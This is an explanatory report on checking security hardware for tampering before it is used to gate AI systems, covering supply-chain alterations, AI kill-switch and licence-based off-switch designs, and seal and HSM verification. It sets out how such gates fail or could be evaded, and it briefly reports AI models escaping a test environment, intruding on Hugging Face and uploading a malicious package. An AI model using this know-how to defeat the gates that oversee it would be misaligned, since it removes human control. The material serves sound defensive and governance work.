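# Verifying that security hardware has not been tampered with before it is commissioned to govern an AI system

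## Security devices and how they are altered before use

A buyer commissions a security device by accepting it, loading its operational keys and putting it into service. Pre-commissioning verification is the buyer's check, before that step, that the device is genuine and that nobody has altered it since it was designed. If an attacker has already altered the device, it may still pass every later check that relies on the device itself. Banks, governments and cloud companies face this problem with the devices that hold their cryptographic keys. It also arises for hardware meant to govern an AI system, such as a module that lets a large model run only while the module receives valid authorisation, because anyone who relies on that limit also relies on the hardware that enforces it.

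In *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a practice guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022) say that a delivered device should be genuine, and that every change to it should have been authorised and expected. They observe that most organisations look only at a computer's visible state and take its provenance on trust, where provenance means the evidence of who made the device, from what parts, and who has held it since. For a device that governs an AI system, the standard expands into five claims about the unit's identity, its parts and firmware, hidden circuitry, custody of the keys, and whether the device controls every path it should.

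### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A buyer can therefore check firmware, the low-level software built into a device, by comparing 32 bytes instead of the whole firmware image. A measurement is a hash that a device records of its firmware, software or configuration before using them. The reference value is the approved value to compare it with.

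A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The private key produces a signature on a message, and the public key lets anyone confirm that this private key signed that exact message. A valid signature does not establish whether someone else has a copy of the private key or whether the message is true. To check that a device holds a private key now, a checker sends it a fresh random number to sign, so that a recorded earlier answer will not pass.

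A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a named company, person or device. Checking it requires the signer's public key, which may have its own certificate. The chain continues until it reaches a key that the checker already trusts for a reason outside the chain, for instance because the manufacturer handed it over in person.

### TPMs, HSMs and roots of trust

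A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip, or a firmware component that does the same job, inside an ordinary computer. As the computer starts, each piece of start-up software computes a hash of the next piece and sends it to the TPM, which keeps a record that later software can extend but cannot rewrite. The TPM signs this record on request. A signed report by a device about its own identity or state is called an attestation, and the person or system that checks it and decides whether to accept the device is called the verifier. A TPM does not stop anything by itself, so something else has to act on its report.

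A hardware security module (HSM) is a hardened device that generates, stores and uses cryptographic keys without releasing them in readable form. For example, a bank's server sends a transaction to the HSM and receives a signature back, so a thief who copies everything on the server does not get the key.

Either device can serve as a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes works correctly because nothing beneath it checks it. When a computer verifies its own start-up, the first piece of code checks the second and the second checks the third, but no code checks the first. In the architecture volume of the NIST guide, Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) describe hardware roots of trust as the foundation for the rest of a system's trust model. An attacker therefore gains the most by corrupting the root of trust, and can do so most easily before the device is commissioned.

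### From design to first use

An HSM can be built around a single security chip. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by a cryptocurrency research organisation, describes how such a chip is made. Engineers first write its logic as code that describes how data moves between registers. Design software then turns the code into a network of logic gates, and the network into a layered image that a factory can print. A few vendors supply that software, and other firms license out ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, whose contents they keep secret. A hostile engineer, block supplier, software vendor or owner of the design company could hide a function in the chip during design, and every chip made from that design would contain it.

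The chip factory, or foundry, prints the designer's layout layer by layer, and its staff could alter the design. The chip is then packaged and tested. Flashbots counts as many as ten parties that may have access to the chip before delivery. A contract manufacturer then solders it to a circuit board with memory, power regulators and connectors, and loads the firmware. Someone on that assembly line could swap or add a part, or load different firmware.

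The chip also needs its own secret key. In key injection, a machine outside the chip generates the key and writes it in. Flashbots rejects this method because whoever runs the machine can keep a copy, and copying the key leaves no physical mark for an inspector to find. A chip can instead generate its key internally from electrical noise. If it waits until the operator has received it, the people who handled it earlier have no key to copy, although they could still have tampered with the noise source.

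During shipping, the HSM passes through distributors, resellers, freight companies and customs, and an intelligence service might recruit, compel or deceive any of them. The threats Diamond and colleagues list include intercepting hardware from legitimate suppliers and creating front companies that pose as suppliers. Receiving the hardware creates further opportunities for tampering. In a hypothetical scenario they describe, a company rushes to install new servers on nights and weekends with help from the reseller's technicians, and finds out weeks later that the machines contain counterfeit parts and malware. The reseller had not known that its warehouse held counterfeits.

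During commissioning, the danger comes mostly from insiders. A staff member could copy an operational key, enrol an extra key holder, or install a unit other than the one that passed inspection.

### Five kinds of alteration

These opportunities lead to five kinds of alteration, which differ in how much of the device they leave untouched.

| Alteration | What the attacker changes | What can remain genuine |
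|---|---|---|
| Substitution or counterfeiting | The whole device, or a main chip | Packaging, seals, outward behaviour |
| Added component | Something extra on the board or in the case | Every original chip, its firmware and its keys |
| Changed firmware | The code the device runs | All the hardware |
| Copied or weakened key | Who knows the key, or how hard it is to find | The hardware, and sometimes the firmware |
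| Hardware Trojan | Circuitry inside a chip, during design or manufacture | The board, the firmware and the chip's markings |

Real attackers combine several kinds of alteration. The security company Kaspersky took apart a counterfeit Trezor Model T, a hardware wallet (a pocket device that holds the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency). According to Kaspersky's *Case study*, the holographic seals on the box and wallet were intact and every function worked. Inside, the counterfeiters had replaced the original microcontroller with a similar model, leaving traces of soldering, and had changed the firmware in three ways. It no longer checked digital signatures at start-up. It chose the recovery phrase, the list of words from which anyone can rebuild the wallet's keys, from 20 stored phrases instead of generating it randomly. If the owner added a password, it used only the first character, which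 left 64 possibilities, including no password. The thieves therefore had 20 × 64 = 1,280 combinations to try, compared with at least 2¹²⁸ for a genuine wallet. They waited a month after the first deposit before taking the money.

An added component can be harder to catch because it need not interfere with anything. Slashdot's *Ledger Confirms Spy Chip Implant Behind Wallet Crypto Thefts* (2026) reports that the wallet maker Ledger confirmed in October 2026 that some of its devices, sold through the Southeast Asian reseller CryptoBilis, contained a spy implant. The devices were real Ledgers. Citing Ledger's own laboratory, Fernandez (2026) explains in *Tampered Ledger* that a small extra microcontroller read the recovery phrase on its way to the screen, and a mobile-phone modem sent it out. The secure chip and the firmware were untouched, and CryptoBilis was on Ledger's list of authorised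 resellers. Tom's Hardware's *Store-bought hardware crypto wallets had secret chips installed* put the thefts at $93 million. By 5 December the rival maker Trezor had found implants in three of its Safe 5 wallets, and Ledger was investigating cases in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Trezor issued an update that neutralises the implant, but EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026) notes that no update protects a phrase the implant has already sent. Anyone who finds such an implant after commissioning therefore has to replace the keys as well as the hardware.

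Governments have done the same to network equipment. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal newsletter article of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged them and put them back in transit. One batch was bound for the internet backbone of Syria's state telecommunications company, and a beacon called back after several months. Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014) quotes the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who made the document public that year, as writing that the agency resealed the boxes with a factory seal. Cisco, whose routers featured in the allegations, responded in its *Customer Recommendations* that the document contained no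 information about specific Cisco products. The document is strong evidence for the practice because it is the agency's own account, but it gives no technical detail of the beacons, which could have been extra hardware, altered firmware or both.

A better-known story of added components has much weaker support. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on server motherboards made for the US company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Apple and Amazon, and an investigations firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and added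 to it in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The Ledger implants confirm that the technique is plausible, but it remains disputed whether anyone used it on Supermicro's boards.

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines with customers in more than 120 countries, is a major example of weakened cryptography. The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, draws on the CIA's internal history of the operation. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the firm in 1970, but the NSA had already designed the workings of its first all-electronic model, the H-460, in 1967. Such machines hide a message by mixing it with a long stream of random-looking characters. The NSA designed a circuit whose stream appeared endless but repeated soon enough for codebreakers to exploit,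 so customers' secret keys gave far less protection than they seemed to.

The owners later required that rigged algorithms be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that any flaw someone did find could pass for a mistake. Two of Crypto's own engineers, who had access to the machine's internal operations, nonetheless concluded that they could break one model by comparing just 100 characters of enciphered text with the original message. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation, assumes that the firm never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and it considers it important that those authorities could examine the devices and even influence their design.

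The remaining kind of alteration is the hardware Trojan, which usually means a change to the circuits that departs from the design the buyer believes in, such as a few extra gates that leak a key when a particular value appears. Crypto AG's machines also had a weakness in their circuits, but they matched their official blueprints, which were themselves rigged. There is no publicly confirmed case of a Trojan being inserted into a commercial security chip, and the evidence that it can work comes from laboratory experiments.

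### Tampering with every unit or with one buyer's

An attacker can alter every unit of a product, some units, or only those going to a particular buyer, and this choice largely determines which checks can detect the tampering.

If every unit carries the same alteration, comparing units will not reveal it. Crypto AG, for example, made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. Two customers with rigged machines could have compared them and found them identical. An inspector can learn a great deal by taking a unit apart, but only with a trustworthy reference to compare it with.

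When an attacker has altered only some units, a buyer can look for them by dismantling a random sample. If a fraction *f* of a large stock is altered and dismantling always exposes the change, the chance of finding at least one altered unit in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one unit in ten is altered, dismantling 30 finds at least one about 96% of the time. If only one unit in a stock of 1,000 is altered, the chance is 3%, and the inspection still uses up 30 devices.

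Intercepting a particular parcel is the extreme form of tampering before use. Testing the same model of router bought in a shop would have revealed nothing about the ones intercepted on their way to Syria, and neither would auditing the manufacturer. Only evidence about the individual unit helps: who has held it, whether its identity and contents match the maker's records, and what a non-destructive inspection shows.

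Buyers can also make targeting harder. Flashbots proposes sending chips to randomly chosen inspectors and then assigning the chips that pass to purchasers at random. A manufacturer who wanted to reach one purchaser would have to alter many chips, and each altered chip raises the chance that an inspector finds the tampering. This protection ends once the chips are assigned, because an attacker can then target a parcel addressed to a particular purchaser.

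The pagers that exploded across Lebanon in September 2024 defeated most of these methods, because the attacker had created the product for its victim. Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, sold them to the armed group Hezbollah through what *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work* (Superville, 2024) describes as shell companies. *Israel's PM acknowledges approval of Hezbollah pager attack* (DW, 2024) reports that the Israeli prime minister later acknowledged approving the attack. A Reuters investigation, published in The Times of Israel as *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*, found that each battery pack hid six grams of plastic explosive between its two cells, with a detonator that contained no metal. Hezbollah put the pagers through airport scanners and reported nothing suspicious. Officials quoted in *More Details on Israel Sabotaging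 Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies* (Schneier) believed that Hezbollah also took some apart.

Comparing one pager with another would not have revealed the tampering, and there was no unaltered version to use as a reference. The pager carried the brand of a real Taiwanese company under licence, but the model and its battery were new, so the agents invented a history for them using web shops, a promotional video and forum posts praising the battery. There was one measurable discrepancy: the battery held much less energy than expected for its 35-gram weight, because the explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the pack's volume. Hezbollah noticed that the battery drained too fast but kept handing out the pagers. The pager attack and a walkie-talkie attack the next day killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400.

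### Why a device's check of itself proves little

The fake Trezor shows why a device's own checks cannot be relied on to reveal tampering. A genuine Trezor checks its firmware's signature at start-up and warns the owner if it is wrong, but the code for that check is in the device, and the counterfeiters deleted it. Whoever controls the firmware also controls what the screen shows. The only visible sign of tampering was the start-up software's version number, 2.0.4. Trezor had never released that version, but the owner could have discovered this only by looking it up elsewhere.

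A useful check therefore runs on equipment that the attacker did not supply and requires a response that an altered device cannot produce. A counterfeit Ledger Nano S Plus that surfaced in April 2026 shows why the first condition matters. It failed the authenticity check when connected to Ledger's real desktop application. But a QR code in the box led buyers to a fake application that declared the same hardware genuine, according to crypto.news' *Researcher uncovers fake Ledger Nano S modified to siphon crypto assets*. VPNCentral's *Fake Ledger wallets sold on online marketplaces* concludes that the fraud is unlikely to work on a buyer who starts with the maker's own software.

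The implanted Ledgers of October 2026 escaped even that test. Ofonagoro (2026) notes in *Ledger Confirms Hardware Wallet Tampering Amid $86M Crypto Theft Reports* that the implants could bypass authenticity checks. This was possible because the secure chip was genuine. It held its original key and could correctly answer any challenge from Ledger's servers. Its answers covered only the chip and the code it ran, not the extra microcontroller reading the line to the screen.

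## Devices that gate an AI system and what must be true of them

An AI system's computation or actions depend on a gating device, which has to permit, limit or stop them when it should. This is harder than keeping a secret, which is all a hardware wallet has to do. Developers mostly gate AI systems in software today. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, no single button turns off a powerful AI system, because it runs across many computers. Companies instead use monitoring software to spot suspicious behaviour, then pause the system or cut off its resources. Hardware gates would put the control where the AI system's own software cannot reach it.

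Engineers have tested the design code for one such gate, a chip module that stops computing on command. Another, an off-switch that needs regular licences, has been proposed but not built. Keys that approve an AI agent's actions are already on sale.

### A module that stops the chip on command

Large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, presents a design for a module inside the GPU that disables or slows computing when a trusted monitor outside the chip sends it a particular message.

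The monitor encrypts the 64-byte message with a secret key and adds a tag that only someone with that key can compute, using a standard method called ChaCha20-Poly1305. The module holds a copy of the key. It uses a tap, invisible to both the operating system and the AI model, to watch data moving from the chip's caches to main memory. When a message arrives, the module checks the tag and a counter. The counter prevents an attacker from resending a recorded message. A valid message switches the restriction on or off.

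Forzani wrote the module in code used to specify chips and tested it with two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module authenticated messages correctly, rejected repeated ones and switched between states as intended. Each check took about 1,376 clock cycles, which would be roughly a microsecond at the clock speed of Nvidia's A100 data-centre GPU. The cryptographic circuitry would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. These results show that the logic works and needs little time or chip area, but they do not cover a manufactured chip or an attack on one.

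Getting the message to the module is harder. Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary sentences by encoding its bytes in the numbers a language model uses to represent each sentence's meaning. But a statistical test could identify the sentences as unnatural, and decoding them left a recognisable pattern in the GPU's activity. Anyone who recognises a stop command in either of these ways may be able to block it.

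In a follow-up study, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) focused on slowing a GPU instead of switching it off. They designed four throttles for the GPU's memory system and tested them in a simulator of an A100. Restricting a resource to an eighth of its normal level cut the speed of AI workloads by up to 80%, while most other kinds of program slowed far less. The study allows for an attacker with physical access to the chip but assumes that nobody can alter its circuitry, an assumption that verification before commissioning has to justify.

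### An off-switch that needs regular licences

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" in an AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data left or right, and stores a usage allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

To raise the allowance, the block generates a fresh random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authoriser, such as a regulator. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key that the factory built permanently into the circuit, then adds a set amount to its allowance. An old licence does not work because it does not match the new number. Each operation uses one unit of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work and the chip's calculations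 fail.

Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then use fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. To remove the chip's restrictions, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, doubts the transistor estimate. Experience with payment cards suggests that protecting such a small circuit against physical attack takes extra area, which the estimate appears to leave out. Ansari classes both hardware off-switches and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a related proposal to place enforcement in a separate processor inside a protective enclosure, as plausible but still in need of research, with no working prototypes.

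### A key that approves an agent's actions

An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, such as paying a supplier or changing a database. Some companies now require a person to approve the riskiest actions with a physical device. The best-known such device is the YubiKey, a small security key made by Yubico. It holds a private key and produces a signature when its owner touches it. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* reports that firmware released on 21 July 2026 lets a person approve one specific action ordered by an agent and leaves a signed record for auditors.

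Wordtext's *Securing agentic AI* describes how the system sends the authorised person a request over a separate channel, with details such as a payment's amount and recipient. The person reads the request and taps the key to approve it. Scoop's *Yubico Partners With IBM And Auth0 To Secure Agentic AI* lists large payments, new production code and access to sensitive data among the actions that would need approval, while the agent handles routine tasks alone. Yubico emphasises that, as with an HSM, the private key never leaves the device.

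A YubiKey cannot stop an action by itself, so the bank or database has to refuse any action that lacks the key's signature. The key also has no screen, so the person reads the request on a phone or computer. Someone who controls that screen could display one payment while the key signs for another. An HSM could do a similar job for a whole organisation by withholding its signature until enough authorised people have approved.

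### How each kind of gate fails

Forzani's module lets the AI system run until it receives a command to stop. Petrie's blocks and the approval key allow nothing to happen without permission. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

| What goes wrong | Gate that stops on command | Gate that runs only on permission |
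|---|---|---|
| The unit breaks | The AI system keeps running and nobody can stop it | The AI system stops |
| Messages cannot get through | The AI system keeps running | The AI system stops when its allowance runs out |
| An attacker makes the unit ignore its instructions | Stop commands have no effect | The AI system runs without a licence |
| An attacker copies the authoriser's key | The attacker can stop or restart the system | The attacker can issue unlimited licences |
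| Someone destroys every copy of the authoriser's key | Nobody can order a stop | Nobody can license the system again |

Operators would notice a broken permission gate immediately because the AI system would stop, but a broken command gate could go unnoticed until an emergency. Sabotage is harder to spot in both cases. If an attacker has altered a licensed chip so that its allowance never runs out, the chip behaves normally as long as valid licences keep arriving. Someone has to withhold a licence or send a stop command to find out whether the gate works.

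A command gate also relies on somebody recognising that a stop is necessary. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring software on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials each, the software missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. With a permission gate, the authoriser can stop issuing licences without first having to detect the AI system misbehaving.

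However, a lost connection can shut down a system that is working properly. Petrie suggests licences that last several days and backups such as satellite links or couriers. But the longer a licence lasts, the longer the AI system can keep running after the authoriser has decided to stop it.

Stopping completely may not be the safest response to a fault, either, because an abrupt halt could cause harm if a hospital or power grid depends on the AI system. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Whoever commissions a gate has to decide in advance how it should behave when it fails, and then check that it behaves that way.

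### Five claims to check before commissioning

The three designs fail in different ways, but all of them depend on the following five claims.

1. **The unit is the right one.** The device in service must be the individual unit that the maker built and the inspectors approved. An operator could escape Forzani's gate by swapping the GPU for one without the module, or one that holds a different key. With an approval key, the bank has to know which person's device produced the signature.

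2. **Its parts and firmware are the approved ones.** The firmware in an approval key decides whether to wait for a touch, so altered firmware could sign without one. Petrie's design depends less on firmware, because the blocks check licences in fixed circuitry and do not trust the processor that delivers them.

3. **Its chips contain no hidden circuitry.** In a security block, a hardware Trojan of a few extra gates could keep the allowance above zero, or make the random numbers repeat so that an old licence works again. Having thousands of blocks does not help if they all copy the same altered design. Petrie therefore recommends using several different block designs in each chip, auditing the final layout, and taking apart a random sample of finished chips.

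4. **Only authorised people can use its keys.** Forzani's module and monitor share a secret, so anyone who copied it during manufacture could forge messages. Petrie's main design keeps no secret on the chip, but a thief who obtained the authoriser's private key could license any amount of computing. Petrie suggests requiring a quorum, a minimum number of key holders who must act together. The buyer also has to check that the public key in the chip really belongs to the authoriser. If a factory had built in an attacker's public key, the chip would accept the attacker's licences.

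5. **The gate covers every path and fails to the intended state.** Petrie warns that an attacker could rewrite a program to use only the parts of a chip that no block controls. An agent that must get approval for payments could likewise look for another route to the bank account.

The simulations by Ma and Forzani show how easily a gate can miss a path. A language model first processes the user's prompt and then generates its answer piece by piece. Making one of the GPU's caches eight times slower to respond slowed generation by 80% but prompt processing by only 3%. Shrinking the same cache to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by 80% but generation by only 3%. Testing either throttle on only one of these stages would therefore make it look ineffective or hide a large gap.

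The fifth claim also differs from the others because it depends on the whole installation. A perfect gate on one group of GPUs has no effect on a copy of the model running elsewhere. Evidence for one claim can also leave another untested. For instance, the implanted Ledger wallets could prove that they contained a genuine secure chip, which supports the first claim, but their extra microcontroller made them fail the second.

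### Who might alter the device

How thoroughly a buyer needs to check depends on who might want to defeat the gate. Ansari divides attackers into three tiers.

Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly attack the software, for example by changing poorly protected firmware, disguising what a program does, or exploiting a mistake in the licence check. Signed firmware and hardware roots of trust can, in principle, stop most of these attacks.

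The middle tier is made up of well-funded non-governmental groups working in countries that leave them alone. They could also attack a chip physically. They might work out a secret key by measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or make the chip accept a false licence by disturbing its voltage at the right moment. Petrie's main concern is an adversary of this kind, a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

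The top tier of attackers is governments, whose laboratories can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari considers this impractical for thousands of chips and sees a greater danger in the supply chain, where a government could add a backdoor to an entire production run. Since no hardware is likely to withstand every attack by a state, Ansari argues for the approach nuclear inspectors take, which is to ensure that an attack at least leaves evidence someone can find later.

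The argument about scale is weaker when one device controls a great deal. If a single HSM authorises a whole data centre, an attacker needs to alter only that HSM, and weeks of laboratory work on it may be worthwhile.

The device's owner could belong to any of these tiers. A bank that buys an HSM wants it to work, but a company that has agreed to limit its AI system might benefit if the limit failed. The company would also possess the hardware, and it might keep the delivery records and choose the installers. A regulator therefore could not rely on the company's own inspection, however careful it was.

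Owners also have reasons to distrust the other side. A government that can withhold licences could shut down a foreign company's chips for political reasons. Petrie adds that attackers might use the security blocks to leak data or interfere with calculations. Even in normal use, each chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which could worry the operator of a data centre kept off outside networks. The owner therefore needs evidence that the gate does nothing beyond its stated function.

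Ansari's tiers do not include the AI system itself, but Ma and Forzani consider an AI agent that can run code on the host computer, rewrite its own low-level GPU programs and interact with the operating system. Such an agent cannot rewire a finished chip, but before commissioning, the gate's design files and firmware are stored on ordinary computers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test, so AI systems can interfere with software supply chains. If an AI system changed a gate's firmware before the maker signed it, the signature would still be valid, and a buyer who checked only the signature would accept the altered code.

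### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require certain companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system or reducing its computing power.

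The bill covers an AI system if it took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown in response. Defying such an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

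The sponsors were responding partly to an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered that case, because its definition of an incident excludes structured testing and OpenAI had not yet released one of the models involved.

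In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy was preparing a separate bill and that senators did not expect any of the AI bills before them to advance.

The House bill contains no requirements for hardware assurance. The word "hardware" appears only in its definition of an AI system. A company could comply entirely through software, and one that chose a hardware gate would not have to check it for tampering, prove its identity or trace its parts. The department would have to verify that a company had obeyed a shutdown order, by methods including on-site inspection and forensic review, but only after an incident and after the company had confirmed that it had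 carried out the order. An altered gate could therefore remain in service until it was needed. The bill does not require the department to address this, but the department could do so in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days or in the rules it would have to issue each year.

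## Custody, seals and locked transport

Someone can alter a device after it leaves the factory and before it reaches its buyer. The simplest evidence about that journey is a custody log. At each handover, whoever takes the device records the time, its serial number and the state of its packaging, and both parties sign. A missing entry or an unexplained delay gives the buyer a reason to reject the device. But the log omits any tampering that the people filling it in miss or conceal. When the NSA diverted routers on their way to Syria, an honest carrier's log might have shown only a slow delivery.

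Some makers also seal the device and send the buyer details of the seal separately. Thales' *Secure Transport Mode*, part of the manual for the Luna HSM 7, explains that the company ships each HSM in a tamper-evident bag and emails the buyer the serial numbers of both the HSM and the bag before shipment. Anyone who opened the parcel could replace a delivery note inside it, but would have to break into the buyer's email to change the numbers sent there.

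An attacker who tears the bag needs another with the same number, and one who swaps the HSM must also copy its serial number. Neither number is secret, since both travel with the goods. Matching numbers therefore rule out only a careless substitution, and any further assurance depends on how hard the bag is to copy or to open without leaving marks.

### How easily people defeat seals

A tamper-evident bag is a kind of seal, meant to reveal entry rather than prevent it. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 seals as a protection for computers and stored data. *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (Johnston, 2006) later summarised 15 years of research by a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Johnston counts a seal as defeated if someone removes it and reseals the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without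 the inspector noticing. By 2006 the team had examined 244 seals in detail, from cheap mechanical ones to electronic ones, and had defeated all of them with tools that almost anyone could get.

| Fastest attack on each seal | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
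| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

These times are for a well-practised person working alone, and becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, because each extra dollar in price added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal.

The evidence that the attacks would fool a real inspector is more mixed. The team developed 393 attacks and confirmed 7% of them in blind or double-blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. Another 7% passed less formal tests. For 52%, the users accepted after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. The team judged the remaining 34% from its own experience, because it had no user or application to test them against. The study is strong evidence that quick, cheap attacks exist, but it does not measure how often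 they would succeed against an alert inspector or give separate figures for shipping bags.

The case for using seals anyway comes largely from the same team. DC Velocity's *It's in the way that you use it* reproduces the team's list of common myths, including the claim that seals have no value because all of them can be defeated. Johnston reports that 60% of the attacks have simple and inexpensive countermeasures, mostly changes in how people fit and inspect the seal, and that another 27% have countermeasures that are feasible but more difficult. Inspectors need to know how attackers defeat the particular seal they are checking, and they need samples of attacked seals to practise on.

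Johnston gives no detection rates for inspectors trained in this way. The advice is also hard for many HSM buyers to follow, because a company that receives two HSMs a year may assign inspection to someone who has never seen a defeated bag. That person can at least get an unused bag from the maker and compare its material, printing and closure with those of the bag that arrived.

Johnston blames the basic design of ordinary seals, which have to preserve a mark of tampering until somebody inspects them. This gives the attacker time to hide the mark or fit a counterfeit seal. The team's prototype "anti-evidence" seals instead store information when someone fits them and erase it at the first sign of tampering. An intruder then has no mark to hide and would have to recreate the erased information.

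### Thales's secure transport mode

Secure transport mode applies a similar idea to the inside of an HSM. Thales ships each new Luna HSM 7 locked in this mode, and the buyer unlocks it as follows.

1. At the factory, the HSM generates a random string of 16 characters, called the Random User String.
2. It gathers information about its own state and generates another random number, which never leaves the device.
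3. It combines all of these into a second 16-character string, the Verification String, and then locks itself so that only a few operations work.
4. Thales emails both strings to the buyer, separately from the email about the bag.
5. The buyer connects the HSM and types in the Random User String. A new unit does not require a login for this.
6. The HSM repeats the calculation using that string, its hidden number and its current state, and displays the result.
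7. The buyer compares the result with the Verification String in the email. If they match, the buyer types "proceed" to unlock the HSM.

If the strings differ, the buyer should first check for a typing mistake. If they still differ on a new HSM, Thales tells the buyer to leave it locked and contact technical support.

According to Thales, a match means that nobody has used or altered the HSM since it entered the mode. That is a fair description for the firmware and for security settings such as keys, policies and roles, which the calculation covers. The calculation does not cover everything in the case, so an implant like those in the Ledger wallets, placed on an HSM's data connection, could leave the result unchanged. The check also cannot detect alterations made before the factory locked the device, because they would be part of the state that the HSM recorded.

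The HSM calculates the answer itself, but the hidden number makes its report harder to fake. A substitute HSM cannot calculate the right answer unless its builder knows that number.

Thales warns that only the intended recipient should have the HSM and the strings together, because an attacker who has both strings can program a fake HSM to give the expected reply. The Verification String alone would be enough if the fake displayed it whatever the buyer typed. The buyer could detect such a fake by entering a wrong string first, since a genuine HSM would then give a different reply, but a fake programmed with both strings would pass this test too. Thales sends both strings in one email, so an attacker with access to the buyer's mailbox would have both.

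Thales requires no login to unlock or relock an HSM that nobody has initialised. An attacker who can change the buyer's email could therefore unlock the new HSM, alter it, lock it again and replace the strings in the email with the new pair. The buyer could detect the replacement by confirming the strings by telephone, using a number they already had. The call would not help against an attacker who had only read the original strings.

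#### False alarms and skipped checks

Organisations can also use the mode when they move an HSM between offices or put it into storage. If the HSM is already in service, its security officer must log in before unlocking it. The calculation includes the number of login attempts remaining, so a single failed login changes the result and makes the check fail even if nobody has tampered with the HSM.

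Other harmless events can also cause a mismatch. The strings will not match if the HSM enters the mode with a tamper alarm still active, or if certain storage areas were active when it lost power and it stayed off for more than two hours. Thales advises customers to review the logs before assuming an attack, and warns that an accidental mismatch can hide whether a real event occurred. Staff who have seen several harmless mismatches may also be quick to dismiss one caused by tampering.

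For an HSM already in service, the manual lets a user who believes a failed comparison was harmless type "proceed" and continue, with or without a factory reset. A user can also skip the comparison by entering any other string and proceeding. An unlocked HSM is therefore no evidence that anyone compared the strings, so the buyer needs a record of both strings, made at the time of the comparison.

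### Enclosures that erase the keys

The hardware between the chips needs a barrier around it for protection. In a typical tamper-responding enclosure, a mesh of fine conducting tracks surrounds the circuit board, and a circuit inside measures the mesh continuously. The HSM keeps its keys in memory that needs constant power, and the circuit erases them if a drill or probe breaks a track.

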